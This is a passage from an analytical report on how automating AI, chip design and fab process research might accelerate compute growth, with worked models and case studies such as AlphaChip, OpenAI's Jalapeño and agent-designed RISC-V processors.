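The 60 percent adjustment generously assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how a loop can weaken when that assumption fails. It describes each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength, so a single weak link weakens the whole loop. If research needs thinking and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, extra thinking stops helping once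 every available test wafer is in use. The link from better AI to better chips then has an elasticity close to zero, whatever the long-run average was.

With β at 0.2 and λ at one, the loop would still accelerate as long as thinking had an elasticity above 0.2. That elasticity might fall below 0.6 when AI labour becomes abundant and fab time does not, but it is hard to say how far. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are optimistic, arguing in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a huge influx of cognitive labour could often bring dramatic progress even in fields that depend heavily on physical experiments. For example, better simulation might replace some test wafers and better judgement might avoid wasting others, though a chipmaker would still need the final tests on real silicon.

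### Forethought's odds and the objections to them

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill turn these estimates into rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after full automation.

| Loops that AI has automated | Chance of accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% |
| Chip technology alone | 65% |
| Chip production alone | 80% |
| Software and chip technology | 75% |
| All three | 90% |

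The combined odds are higher because the returns of the individual loops add up. For software, the authors cite an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), so even a modest contribution from chips could push the total above one. But the loops can also fail together. If more compute stopped making AI more intelligent, for instance, both hardware loops would weaken.

Production gets the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. This means r starts at one, and any improvement in robot technology raises it. Scarce raw materials would lower r, but according to the paper, innovation has historically more than compensated for scarcity.

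If robot technology didn't improve, the number of robots would grow exponentially, and the ratio between two countries' robot numbers would stay the same if they used the same robots. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Chips improve much faster. By Forethought's comparison, costs halve after only 0.2 doublings under Moore's law, compared with three for the economy as a whole.

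The authors call their paper a rough research note, and their probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The probabilities also apply only after AI has taken over all the relevant work, which it has not done today. Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether AI already contributes enough to AI research for self-sustaining acceleration. They calculate that this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents launched, but they think it has been rising recently and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

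In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Epoch AI economist Phil Trammell objects to using historical returns. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this can't be true, because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test the results, probably several times over.

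In Trammell's account, the tools for dividing up work and combining the results limit how much research effort can be useful. If those tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, a technological explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. He still expects an explosion, but says that nobody has measured how fast the tools improve well enough to predict when it will happen.

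This objection seems particularly strong for chips. The research effort in Bloom and colleagues' data grew by about 7 percent a year, slowly enough for laboratories and fabs to expand alongside it. A sudden hundredfold increase in AI engineers would be far outside the range of those data, and many of the engineers would be waiting for the same wafers.

The hardware loop might, however, need much less than full automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several connected fields of research, where progress in one raises productivity in the others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 percent of the work elsewhere. Ord's point about generation times still applies to the six-year figure, because growth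 can become infinite only if those times shrink towards zero.

### How long better chips take to change the total

A hardware breakthrough affects only the chips made afterwards, and AI companies keep using their old chips after they get better ones. The effect on total compute therefore depends on how quickly the stock of chips grows.

Suppose the leader's stock of compute starts at 1 and would normally grow 2.5-fold a year. AI then finds a way to make every new chip twice as good, while the number of chips produced stays on its old path. If the improvement takes effect immediately, the leader adds 3 units in the first year instead of 1.5 and ends the year with 4 units, 1.6 times the baseline of 2.5.

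In practice, the leader has to finish the design, manufacture the chips, package them and install them. If that takes 18 months, its stock after one year is the same as the baseline. After two years, the baseline is 6.25 units, of which 2.3 arrived in the last six months. Those count double, so the total is 8.55, or 1.37 times the baseline. If the improvement requires new fabs that take three years to build, it adds nothing until the fourth year.

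| Delay before better chips arrive | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.84 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 18 months | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| 3 years | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

If growth is g-fold a year and the delay is d years, the multiple after t years is 2 − g^(d − t), for any t greater than d. The multiple approaches 2 but never exceeds it. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a permanent doubling equals about nine months of growth, so this breakthrough would eventually put the laggard about nine months further behind if the laggard never matched it.

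If the laggard does match it, most of the advantage disappears quickly. Suppose neither side faces a delay, but the laggard makes the same improvement two years after the leader. The leader's extra advantage peaks at 1.84-fold, then falls to 1.21-fold a year later and 1.07-fold a year after that, because the laggard's better chips soon outnumber its old ones.

Rapid growth in the stock therefore helps the leader benefit from a breakthrough, but it also helps the laggard catch up. If growth fell to 1.7-fold a year, as Romeo Dean's forecast implies for the years after 2027, the leader with no delay would have 1.41 times the baseline after one year instead of 1.6 times.

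The delay matters most when the leader is only slightly ahead in AI. If the laggard is only a year behind in AI, it can start designing equally good chips before the leader has installed any of its own. The leader still gets its better chips a year earlier, but it can't use them to extend its lead before the laggard has comparable AI.

### When the gap widens, holds or closes

A single breakthrough changes the ratio of the leader's compute to the laggard's only once. If their growth rates stay different, the ratio is multiplied every year by the leader's growth factor divided by the laggard's. How the time lag changes depends on whether the laggard follows the leader's path or grows at its own rate.

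| Pattern of growth | Compute ratio | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both grow exponentially at the same rate | Holds | Holds |
| Both move to the same faster rate on the same date | Holds | Shrinks |
| Laggard follows the leader's accelerating path | Widens | Holds |
| Laggard follows the leader's slowing path | Closes | Holds |
| Leader keeps a higher exponential rate | Widens | Grows |
| Laggard keeps a higher exponential rate | Closes | Shrinks |

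We should expect the slowing path if returns to research are below one, or fall below one as chips approach physical limits. For example, if compute grows with the square of time, a leader in its fourth year has four times as much compute as a rival two years behind. By its tenth year, the same two-year lead gives it only 1.6 times as much.

The ratio between the leader and the laggard will keep growing only if the leader keeps finding improvements faster than the laggard can reproduce or buy them, and if factories turn those improvements into chips before the laggard's AI catches up. If Nvidia's output grew fourfold a year from 2026 and Huawei's grew 2.5-fold, the ratio between them would rise from 26 to about 170 in four years. If the growth rates were reversed, Huawei would catch up in about seven years.

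## Automating chip design

Most chip design work is writing code, running tests and fixing what fails, which AI agents already do well in software. Better design is also the quickest way to widen a lead through hardware, because existing fabs need only a new set of masks to make a new chip. A design that gets 20 percent more computing power out of each wafer gives the leader as much extra logic capacity as 20 percent more fabs would.

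### From requirements to tape-out

Bringing a new leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). Companies rarely publish a breakdown by step, so the durations and staffing below are rough estimates. The steps overlap, so their durations add up to more than the length of the whole project.

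| Step | Duration | Staff | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3–6 months | Tens | Proposes and simulates options, while people choose |
| Hardware description code | 6–12 months | Tens to over a hundred | Writes and revises code, alone for small processors |
| Verification | 9–18 months | Often the largest group | Writes tests, traces bugs and fixes them |
| Physical layout | 6–12 months | Tens to over a hundred | Places blocks, improves circuits, runs layout software |
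| Sign-off | 1–3 months | Tens | Runs checks and fixes violations on small designs |
| Tape-out | Days | A few | Little, since people approve the spending |

Architects decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, which number formats it will use and how data will reach it. Engineers then write the hardware description code, usually in Verilog.

Verification starts while engineers are still writing the design. They run test programs on a simulated version of the chip and compare the results with a reference. Simulation is slow, so they also use emulators, machines that can be configured to behave like the unfinished chip and run real software. Synopsys (2026), which sells design software and emulators, describes emulation models of up to 20 billion logic gates for AMD's MI455X, an AI processor. Krishna and colleagues note that verification often takes more than half of total spending.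 A single tape-out, in which the finished design is sent for manufacturing, can cost tens of millions of dollars.

The layout software builds the chip from small standard circuits called cells. If a signal takes too long to cross the chip, the engineers change the layout or even the code and try again. Sign-off consists of final checks that the layout obeys the fab's rules, matches the code and runs at the intended speed.

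### AlphaChip and the dispute over its layouts

Layout was the first of these steps where a large company said AI could match its experts. Google's AlphaChip, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021, arranges a chip's macros, large blocks that mostly hold memory. It places them one at a time on a grid, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early account of the method, reported layouts better than or comparable to those of human experts on modern AI chips. The system also became faster and better as it trained on more designs. Google said the system needed less than six hours for work that took engineers months.

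Outside researchers disputed that the method was better than older algorithms. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) compares it with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less and less often as it runs. On a 7-nanometre test design with 532 macros, annealing produced shorter wires and a better score in much less time.

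Google's reply, *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), objected that the critics had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, had given it too little computing power and had stopped training too early. The critics later revised their assessment to include the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, and annealing still did better. That result answers the objection about pre-training, at least for the designs the critics could test.

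Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it used AlphaChip layouts in three generations of its TPU, the AI processor in its own data centres, which competes with Nvidia's chips. Google reports that AlphaChip made the wires in the blocks it arranged about 3 to 6 percent shorter than Google's engineers did. Outsiders can't check this because the designs are confidential. Even if the figures are right, shorter wires in some blocks would change the speed of the whole chip by a smaller percentage, so the outcome of the dispute over AlphaChip matters little to a compute gap.

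### AI-designed circuits at Nvidia and Google

Nvidia has manufactured AI-designed circuits in large numbers. Its researchers trained a system to design adders and similar arithmetic circuits. In 2022 they reported that one of these circuits was as fast as the version from leading design software and 25 percent smaller. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed this way. These circuits are tiny parts of a chip with 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia did not say how much they added to its overall performance.

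Nvidia also automated most of the work of redrawing its library of standard cells for each new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, its chief scientist, said in 2022 that this had taken ten people most of a year, while an AI system could complete 92 percent of the cells in a few days on a few processors. People did the rest. The saving in labour is large, but this is one of many tasks that designers do in parallel.

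Google took a more general approach with AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the procedure. A programmer provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. Language models suggest changes, and the system compiles and tests each new version. It stores the best correct programs in a database and draws its next starting points from them.

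In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary bits in a TPU circuit for matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models. TPU designers checked the change and included it in a coming chip. Google gave no figure for the gain in speed or area, and said that conventional design software had independently found the same saving at a later step. The change therefore probably made little difference to the finished chip, though a language model had correctly improved code that experts had already heavily optimised.

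### Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip

Engineers at OpenAI have used AI much more broadly, on a chip called Jalapeño that is made for inference (running finished models). OpenAI (2026) announced it in June with Broadcom, which turned OpenAI's design into a physical chip. The chip is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (Shilov 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process (TechInsights, *OpenAI Jalapeño*).

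The team behind OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI credits AI with exploring implementations, speeding up measurement and verification, and improving the arithmetic circuits so that more computing power fitted on the chip (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). Roach reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) that OpenAI halved the typical development time.

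Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whose firm SemiAnalysis runs the public benchmark that OpenAI used, date the start of the work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out. The nine-month figure may leave out the early work. Neither figure shows how much AI contributed, because OpenAI also had Broadcom's experience and designed for a narrower task than a general-purpose Nvidia chip handles.

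By June 2026, samples of the Jalapeño chip were running AI models in the laboratory at the planned speed and power. In OpenAI's tests on three publicly available models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300. SemiAnalysis also tested the chip in OpenAI's laboratories and found it highly competitive, which Shan and colleagues call unusual for a company's first chip.

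The Nvidia systems in this comparison use an older TSMC process and older memory, so design accounts for only part of the advantage. Nvidia's Rubin is a closer contemporary, and Jon Peddie Research estimates that the total cost of using the two chips is about the same. AI-assisted design has therefore helped a newcomer produce a chip roughly equal to the best commercial one, at least for inference. Most of the resulting gain, however, went to a company that was already on the leading side.

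AI has improved greatly since it helped with Jalapeño, whose tape-out would have been in autumn 2025, counting 16 months from mid-2024. A more recent project suggests larger gains. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that work with OpenAI's models condensed about a year of chip development into less than five months. PPA combines power, performance and area, so a 14 percent improvement does not necessarily make the chip 14 percent faster. The chip is not yet on sale, so nobody can compare it with a commercial rival.

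### Agents that design whole processors

The same models can also design a complete but small processor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved existing processor cores and designed one from a specification. The cores use RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions. Most researchers in this field choose it because anyone can build on it.

The start-up Verkor had given the same kind of task to an agent called Design Conductor in March. Given a 219-word specification, the agent produced several versions of a processor, down to the finished layout, in 12 hours without human help. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, wrote and tested each module, and assembled the processor. It then ran test programs on both its design and Spike, a simulator that shows what a correct RISC-V processor would do.

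Whenever the two disagreed, the agent traced the error to its source. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out instructions it should have skipped. The agent found the first wrong value, worked out which instruction had written it, and identified the faulty logic. Once all the tests passed, it changed the circuits to raise the clock speed and tried several complete layouts.

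The best version would run at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the target of 1.6. Krishna and colleagues compare its score on a standard test to that of a low-end Intel laptop processor from 2011. Without its memory caches, it occupies about 0.0028 square millimetres, so roughly 280,000 copies would fit on a die the size of one of Blackwell's. The speed is a software prediction, because the layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs.

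*ChipOmni* (2026) extends the approach to a complete small system, with a processor, memory and connections to other devices. Its agent turned a written specification into a layout of 5.42 square millimetres with 224,181 cells. The layout met its timing targets and passed the standard checks that it follows manufacturing rules and matches the circuit description.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work. AI agents did the detailed design, using 115 simulations and 40 implementations on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to act like another circuit. Models from OpenAI or Anthropic coordinated some of the work, but a Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, did the implementation and analysis. Small-scale design therefore does not seem to need the best American AI for every step.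 Chinese companies also already sell design software with AI agents.

| Project | Human role | Furthest stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* | Guided debugging and synthesis | One processor on an FPGA, another converted into gates | Simple 32-bit class processors |
| Krishna and colleagues | Wrote the specification | Layout | Processor core like a 2011 low-end laptop chip |
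| *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* | Set goals and approved work | Running on an FPGA | Small processor core |
| *ChipOmni* | None after the start | Layout that passed sign-off | Small system with 224,181 cells |

None of the four projects produced a manufactured chip, and their designs are much smaller than a commercial AI chip such as Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors. Krishna and colleagues say their agent also fixed errors in a much larger processor design and had no particular trouble with millions of lines of code, but they expect experienced architects to remain essential. The agent sometimes treated hardware code as if it ran line by line like ordinary software, and once assumed that fewer lines would make a faster circuit. When the specification omitted a target for how many clock cycles an instruction should take, the agent sometimes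 produced a significantly slower processor.

### What the toolmakers promise

Verkor predicts that teams using such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 months today. Cadence, Siemens and the start-up ChipAgents each advertise up to ten times the productivity for some of their AI tools. Cognichip, another start-up, says it can halve development time and cut costs by three-quarters. These figures usually describe particular tasks or the best cases. A tenfold gain on one task also does not necessarily make the whole project ten times faster, because engineers may spend most of their time waiting for another step.

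Gains reported from customers' designs are smaller. Synopsys reported in 2023 that its AI tool had helped SK Hynix reduce the area of the cells in a design by 15 percent, which made the whole die 5 percent smaller. A fab could cut about 5 percent more dies from each wafer as a result. Synopsys still chose which result to publish, but the example shows that a gain in one part of a chip is smaller when measured across the whole chip.

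The broadest survey of design projects, by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, found in 2024 that only 14 percent of custom chips worked well enough the first time to avoid another round of manufacturing. That was the lowest share in about two decades of surveys, even though design software had included AI features for years. Designs had also become more complex, so the tools may have helped, but not enough to offset the added complexity. The survey is too old to be strong evidence about the agents of 2026.

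### How much a better design adds to each wafer

Nvidia's recent chips give a rough idea of how much design can add when the manufacturing process hardly changes. TSMC made the H100 and its successor, the B200, on closely related processes. The H100 performs about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second on one large die. The B200 performs about 4.5 quadrillion on two dies of similar size, or 2.25 quadrillion per die, a gain of about 14 percent.

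The B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, at twice the speed. Counting 4-bit operations, each of its dies does about 2.3 times as much computation as the H100's die. Much of the recent progress in AI chips has come from using shorter numbers, but this can't continue for long because there are few bits left to remove. Less precise arithmetic also doesn't suit every model, and training is harder to adapt to it than inference.

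A larger redesign can improve a chip's performance even when the manufacturing process stays the same. Nvidia's GTX 980 of 2014 used the same process as its GTX 780 Ti of 2013 and was slightly faster in games, although the newer die was 29 percent smaller. Gaming performance per unit of area therefore rose by at least 40 percent, partly because Nvidia left out circuits for scientific computing that games don't need.

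Jalapeño appears to fit the same range. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that it performs up to 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with 15 quadrillion for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra uses two large dies, so Jalapeño does about 1.8 times as much per die. But Jalapeño's 3-nanometre process probably fits 1.3 to 1.6 times as much circuitry into the same area. Dividing by that leaves a factor of about 1.1 to 1.4 for design, some of which comes from specialising in inference.

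A gain of 10 to 40 percent per generation thus seems realistic from design alone. Designers can gain more by changing the number format or narrowing the chip's purpose. If AI gave Nvidia 20 percent more output per wafer and Huawei made no similar gain, Nvidia's output would rise from 26 to 31 times Huawei's. At 2.5-fold growth a year, Huawei would fall about two and a half months further behind.

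### A tenfold cut in design time

Suppose a company needs 24 months to get from specification to tape-out and another 12 months to manufacture, test and install the first chips. Judging by OpenAI's figures for Jalapeño, the second stage can take longer than that. The chip probably taped out in autumn 2025, and OpenAI planned to deploy the first ones by the end of 2026, about 14 months later, which is longer than the nine months of design.

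If AI makes design ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole project takes 14.4 months instead of 36, so it is only 2.5 times as fast.

| | Today | Design ten times as fast | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to tape-out | 24 months | 2.4 months | 0 |
| Tape-out to first servers | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Total | 36 months | 14.4 months | 12 months |
| Generations in six years | 2 | 5 | 6 |
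| Performance after six years | 1.7 times | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |

The last two rows assume that the company finishes each chip before it begins the next, and that each new design makes its chips 30 percent better. After six years, the faster company's newest chips would be 2.2 times as good as they would otherwise have been. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, that improvement equals about ten months of growth. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold cut, since removing the remaining 2.4 months would add only one more generation.

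Large chip companies already work on more than one generation of chips at once. Nvidia now introduces a new AI chip about once a year because one team designs the next chip while another brings the current one into production. Faster design would let its engineers wait 21.6 months longer before finalizing a design, so they could adapt it to newer AI models. If design ideas improve chips by 15 percent a year, the extra time would produce a one-time gain of a factor of about 1.3, equal to about three months of growth in compute.

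The gain could be larger if AI also made each design better. When design is cheap, a team can produce many complete designs and keep the best one, as Verkor's agent did on a small scale. If the five faster generations each added 50 percent instead of 30, performance would rise 7.6-fold in six years. There is no evidence from past chips made on an unchanged process that designers could sustain gains of 50 percent per generation, though they have never had as much engineering labour as AI would supply.

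### Where faster design stops helping

Verification becomes more important as design gets faster. If a serious bug reaches the first chips, the company has to correct the masks and manufacture the chips again. If this takes six months, the delay is two and a half times as long as the entire design took in the example. AI that found more bugs before tape-out could therefore save more time than AI that wrote code faster, even without speeding up the fab.

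Finding these bugs will probably be harder for AI chips than for small RISC-V processors. Verkor's agent could check its work against Spike, which defined the right answer for every instruction, but a new AI chip has no such complete reference. Engineers have to decide what thousands of units should do when they exchange data at the same time, and an agent's design can pass every test and still be wrong if the tests leave out an important case.

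A finished chip also needs software. Programmers have to write kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's main operations efficiently on a particular chip. OpenAI says each new family of models still needs new kernels for Jalapeño, but AI is quickly reducing this work. With its help, the team got three unplanned models running well within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. Using AI to write kernels may help newcomers most, since Nvidia's mature software has been one of the main reasons to buy its chips.

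Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, is harder to improve through chip design. To produce each word or part of a word, the chip has to read many of the language model's stored values from HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that Jalapeño has 216 gigabytes of HBM and can read up to 15.4 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading all of the memory once takes 14 milliseconds. If a model filled the memory and needed every value at each step, the chip could complete at most 71 steps a second, however many arithmetic units it had.

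Designers can still use the available bandwidth better. Jalapeño pairs each of its 64 core slices with its own slice of memory, which reduces delays as data moves across the chip. But the peak bandwidth depends on HBM, which only a few companies make. If a chip spends 70 percent of its time waiting for memory, doubling its arithmetic speed makes it only 1.18 times as fast overall.

A good design also does not guarantee a large supply of chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. Because Jalapeño can't train new models, the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. Jon Peddie Research expects hardware supply and data centre operations to limit the chip's deployment, and puts OpenAI's near-term goal at 100 megawatts. Even if all of that power went to the chips,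 it could run only about 140,000 Jalapeños at their rated 700 watts. By comparison, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026.

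## Automating manufacturing research and the search for higher yields

Chip designers must work within a fab's manufacturing process, a fixed sequence of steps, materials and machine settings. A better process makes transistors smaller or cuts their power use. Developing a better process and raising its yield both depend on experiments with real silicon, so AI can't speed them up as easily as it speeds up design.

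### From trial wafers to mass production

According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, its engineers were setting up a baseline for A14, the process that will follow its 2-nanometre generation, and had begun to raise the yield. A baseline is a complete sequence of steps that produces working transistors. For the 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production that year, they settled the baseline, raised the yield, made the transistors and wires faster, and tested reliability. TSMC spent about $8 billion on research and development in 2025.

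In each round of this work, engineers choose settings such as gas flow, pressure and temperature for every step, then send a batch of wafers, called a lot and typically numbering 25, through the fab. Instruments measure the wafers along the way. At the end, testers find out which dies work, and analysts cut open some of the bad ones and look at them under an electron microscope. The engineers work out what went wrong, change the settings and start another lot.

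The causes of defects are hard to find because the manufacturing steps affect each other, and a change in step 50 might produce a defect in step 350. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* (2026), a batch of wafers went through 200 to 500 steps in processes of 40 nanometres and above, but may go through 1,000 to 2,000 in the most advanced ones. A full record of one batch can take up 300 to 800 gigabytes. Fabs used to keep only samples and averages, which made it harder to trace a fault to its source.

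| Stage | Thinking | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a run | Choosing settings and measurements | Little, apart from new masks |
| Running the wafers | Little | About four months for a complete run |
| Finding the causes of defects | Comparing data and forming hypotheses | Cutting samples and imaging them |
| Reliability tests | Predicting how long chips will last | Weeks or months under heat and voltage |

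The four-month figure comes from Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, which says a 2-nanometre wafer typically takes 120 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). Engineers don't always wait that long, because they can test a few steps on wafers that skip the rest and start new lots before the old ones finish. But some defects appear only after a complete run, and a common reliability test takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

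Reaching a commercial yield has taken longer as chips have become more complex. According to Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*, older chips took three to six months after tape-out to reach one, while the most advanced chips now take about a year.

### A Samsung engineer's estimate

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States supposes that AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed. He estimates that worldwide capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would then grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year, instead of 14 percent. After three years, the industry would have 8 to 11 percent more capacity than without AGI.

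He accepts that AI would do the engineers' analysis and planning fast enough that office work would no longer cause delays. However, leading fabs have historically needed one to two years of production runs to tune a process, and each run can take months. He doubts that simulation can replace the runs, because nobody fully understands how the steps interact, the sensors may not pick up the signal that matters, and some faults appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. He also points to how long it takes to build EUV machines and fabs, and doubts that humanoid robots would change much.

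The engineer is 70 to 80 percent confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks, but he calls the estimate of 20 to 30 percent "ultimately a guess". He multiplies the growth rate of 14 percent by 1.2 and by 1.3, and neither factor follows from the length of a run or a reliability test. The bottlenecks are good evidence that the acceleration has a limit, but they don't show where it is.

His choice of measure also leaves out much of what AI might achieve. The 14 percent comes from the industry association SEMI, which counts how many wafers fabs can process. A fab that raised its yield from 50 to 70 percent would make 40 percent more working chips, but its wafer capacity would stay the same. Yet yield is the first area where he expects AGI to have a high impact, and he works on it himself.

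His argument about simulation seems stronger, though he asks for an essentially perfect model of the physics. A much cruder simulation would be valuable if it let engineers skip some of the runs.

Even if his estimate is right, the faster growth in wafer capacity would add little to AI compute in the short term. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, mostly because AI chips are taking a larger share of wafers and each chip is getting better. If wafer capacity grew 18.2 percent a year instead of 14 and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 2.6-fold. The difference would matter more if wafers became the main limit on supply, as Romeo Dean forecasts for the years after 2027.

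The engineer lists five observations that would change his mind:

- AI predicts yields accurately without physical wafer runs.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- Builders get concrete to full strength in hours instead of weeks.
- Someone finds a way to print the finest patterns without EUV and can quickly manufacture the equipment.
- Automation turns out to have removed the need for trial and error in some other complex physical industry.

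The second of these is too narrow, because machines that print more wafers an hour would have much the same effect as more machines.

### Six runs in sequence

Suppose a new process needs six complete runs, each depending on the results of the one before. Each run takes 120 days, and engineers then need 30 days to find the causes of the defects and choose new settings. Reliability tests at the end of development take another 90 days. The total is 6 × (120 + 30) + 90 = 990 days, or about 33 months. Analysis accounts for 180 of those days.

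| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 days | 1.0 |
| Instant analysis | 810 days | 1.2 |
| Runs of 50 days | 570 days | 1.7 |
| Three runs instead of six | 540 days | 1.8 |
| Instant analysis and three runs | 450 days | 2.2 |
| All three changes | 240 days | 4.1 |

AI that worked ten times as fast as the engineers, as in the Samsung estimate, would finish the analysis in 3 days and the whole project in 828 days. Making it infinitely fast would save only another 18 days. AI that made better decisions could save much more, because each run it eliminated would save 150 days.

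Fast analysis becomes more valuable as the runs get shorter. If each run took 15 days, the original project would take 360 days, and instant analysis would cut that to 180. A company that had already shortened its runs would therefore gain more from the same AI.

The example probably exaggerates the wait, since fabs usually give development lots priority over ordinary production and don't run those lots strictly one after another. TSMC, like Nvidia, also works on several generations at once, so finishing one generation 15 months early wouldn't bring every later one forward by the same amount.

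### Learning more from each run

Lam Research, which makes etching machines, ran the clearest experiment on whether algorithms can reduce the number of trials. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) set up a game in which players looked for machine settings that would etch a deep, narrow hole to a precise shape. Players tested their settings on a simulator calibrated on real data instead of on wafers. Each set of settings cost a player $1,000, and each batch cost another $1,000.

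The best of the six process engineers reached the target for $105,000. Three optimisation algorithms that started with no knowledge of the process beat that engineer in only 13 of 300 attempts. The researchers let one of the failed attempts continue, and it reached the target after $739,000. When the engineer started the work and the best algorithm finished it, the median cost fell to $52,000.

The engineers made fast progress at first because they knew roughly how pressure, power and gases affect an etch. The algorithm did better later, when the engineers struggled to get every measurement right at once. The timing of the handover from engineer to algorithm mattered a lot, because the algorithm needed enough data from the engineer's trials, but waiting too long wasted money on extra ones.

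Halving the cost does not necessarily halve the time. The engineers tried an average of four settings per batch, while the algorithms tried one. At the game's prices, $20,000 buys either four batches with 16 trials between them or ten batches with one trial each. On a real machine, the ten batches could take longer despite having fewer trials. The game also covered just one step, and running a fab is difficult partly because a good result at one step can cause trouble at another.

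Current language models contain a good deal of information about plasma chemistry, which the algorithms of 2023 lacked, so they might be able to do the engineer's part as well. *VPEvolve* (2026) applies this idea to mask correction, in which engineers distort the pattern on a mask so that the wafer ends up with the right shapes. The system gives a language model process manuals, tools for analysing layouts and ten trials per case with commercial software, and the results of each trial inform the next. The trials need no wafers, and the test cases come from an academic model of an old 45-nanometre process, so the trials are much easier to repeat than experiments in a fab.

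Kanarik and colleagues expect the shortage of data to persist. Close to the target, small interactions between settings start to matter, and a model built on earlier data needs new measurements there. Each measurement costs more than a thousand dollars, so engineers usually test only about a hundred combinations out of possibly trillions.

Fabs can learn more from each run by keeping the full record of each lot, and AI can search far more of that record than engineers could. Fabs can also run experiments in parallel by giving the 25 wafers in a lot different settings at selected steps, and AI could plan these experiments much more thoroughly than a small team can. But some problems hide others, however many wafers are in the lot. If a broken wire keeps a circuit from working, no one can measure the circuit's speed until someone fixes the wire.

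### Shortening the runs

A wafer spends much of its time in a fab waiting for a machine. Some machines, such as furnaces, treat many wafers at once, and the first wafers to arrive wait until the batch is full. Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually. It aims to cut the time to process a 2-nanometre wafer from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders.

In *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2024), Rapidus executive Kazunari Ishimaru showed a simulation, first published in 2000, in which processing wafers individually cut their time in the fab by 40 percent. The reduction reached 60 percent when lots also shrank from 25 wafers to 13. He expects the approach to provide a hundred times as much data, which AI would use to improve yield. In an abstract for the same talk, Ishimaru put the current time for an advanced wafer at nearly six months, but Rapidus later gave a figure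 of 120 days, so the size of the saving depends on the starting point.

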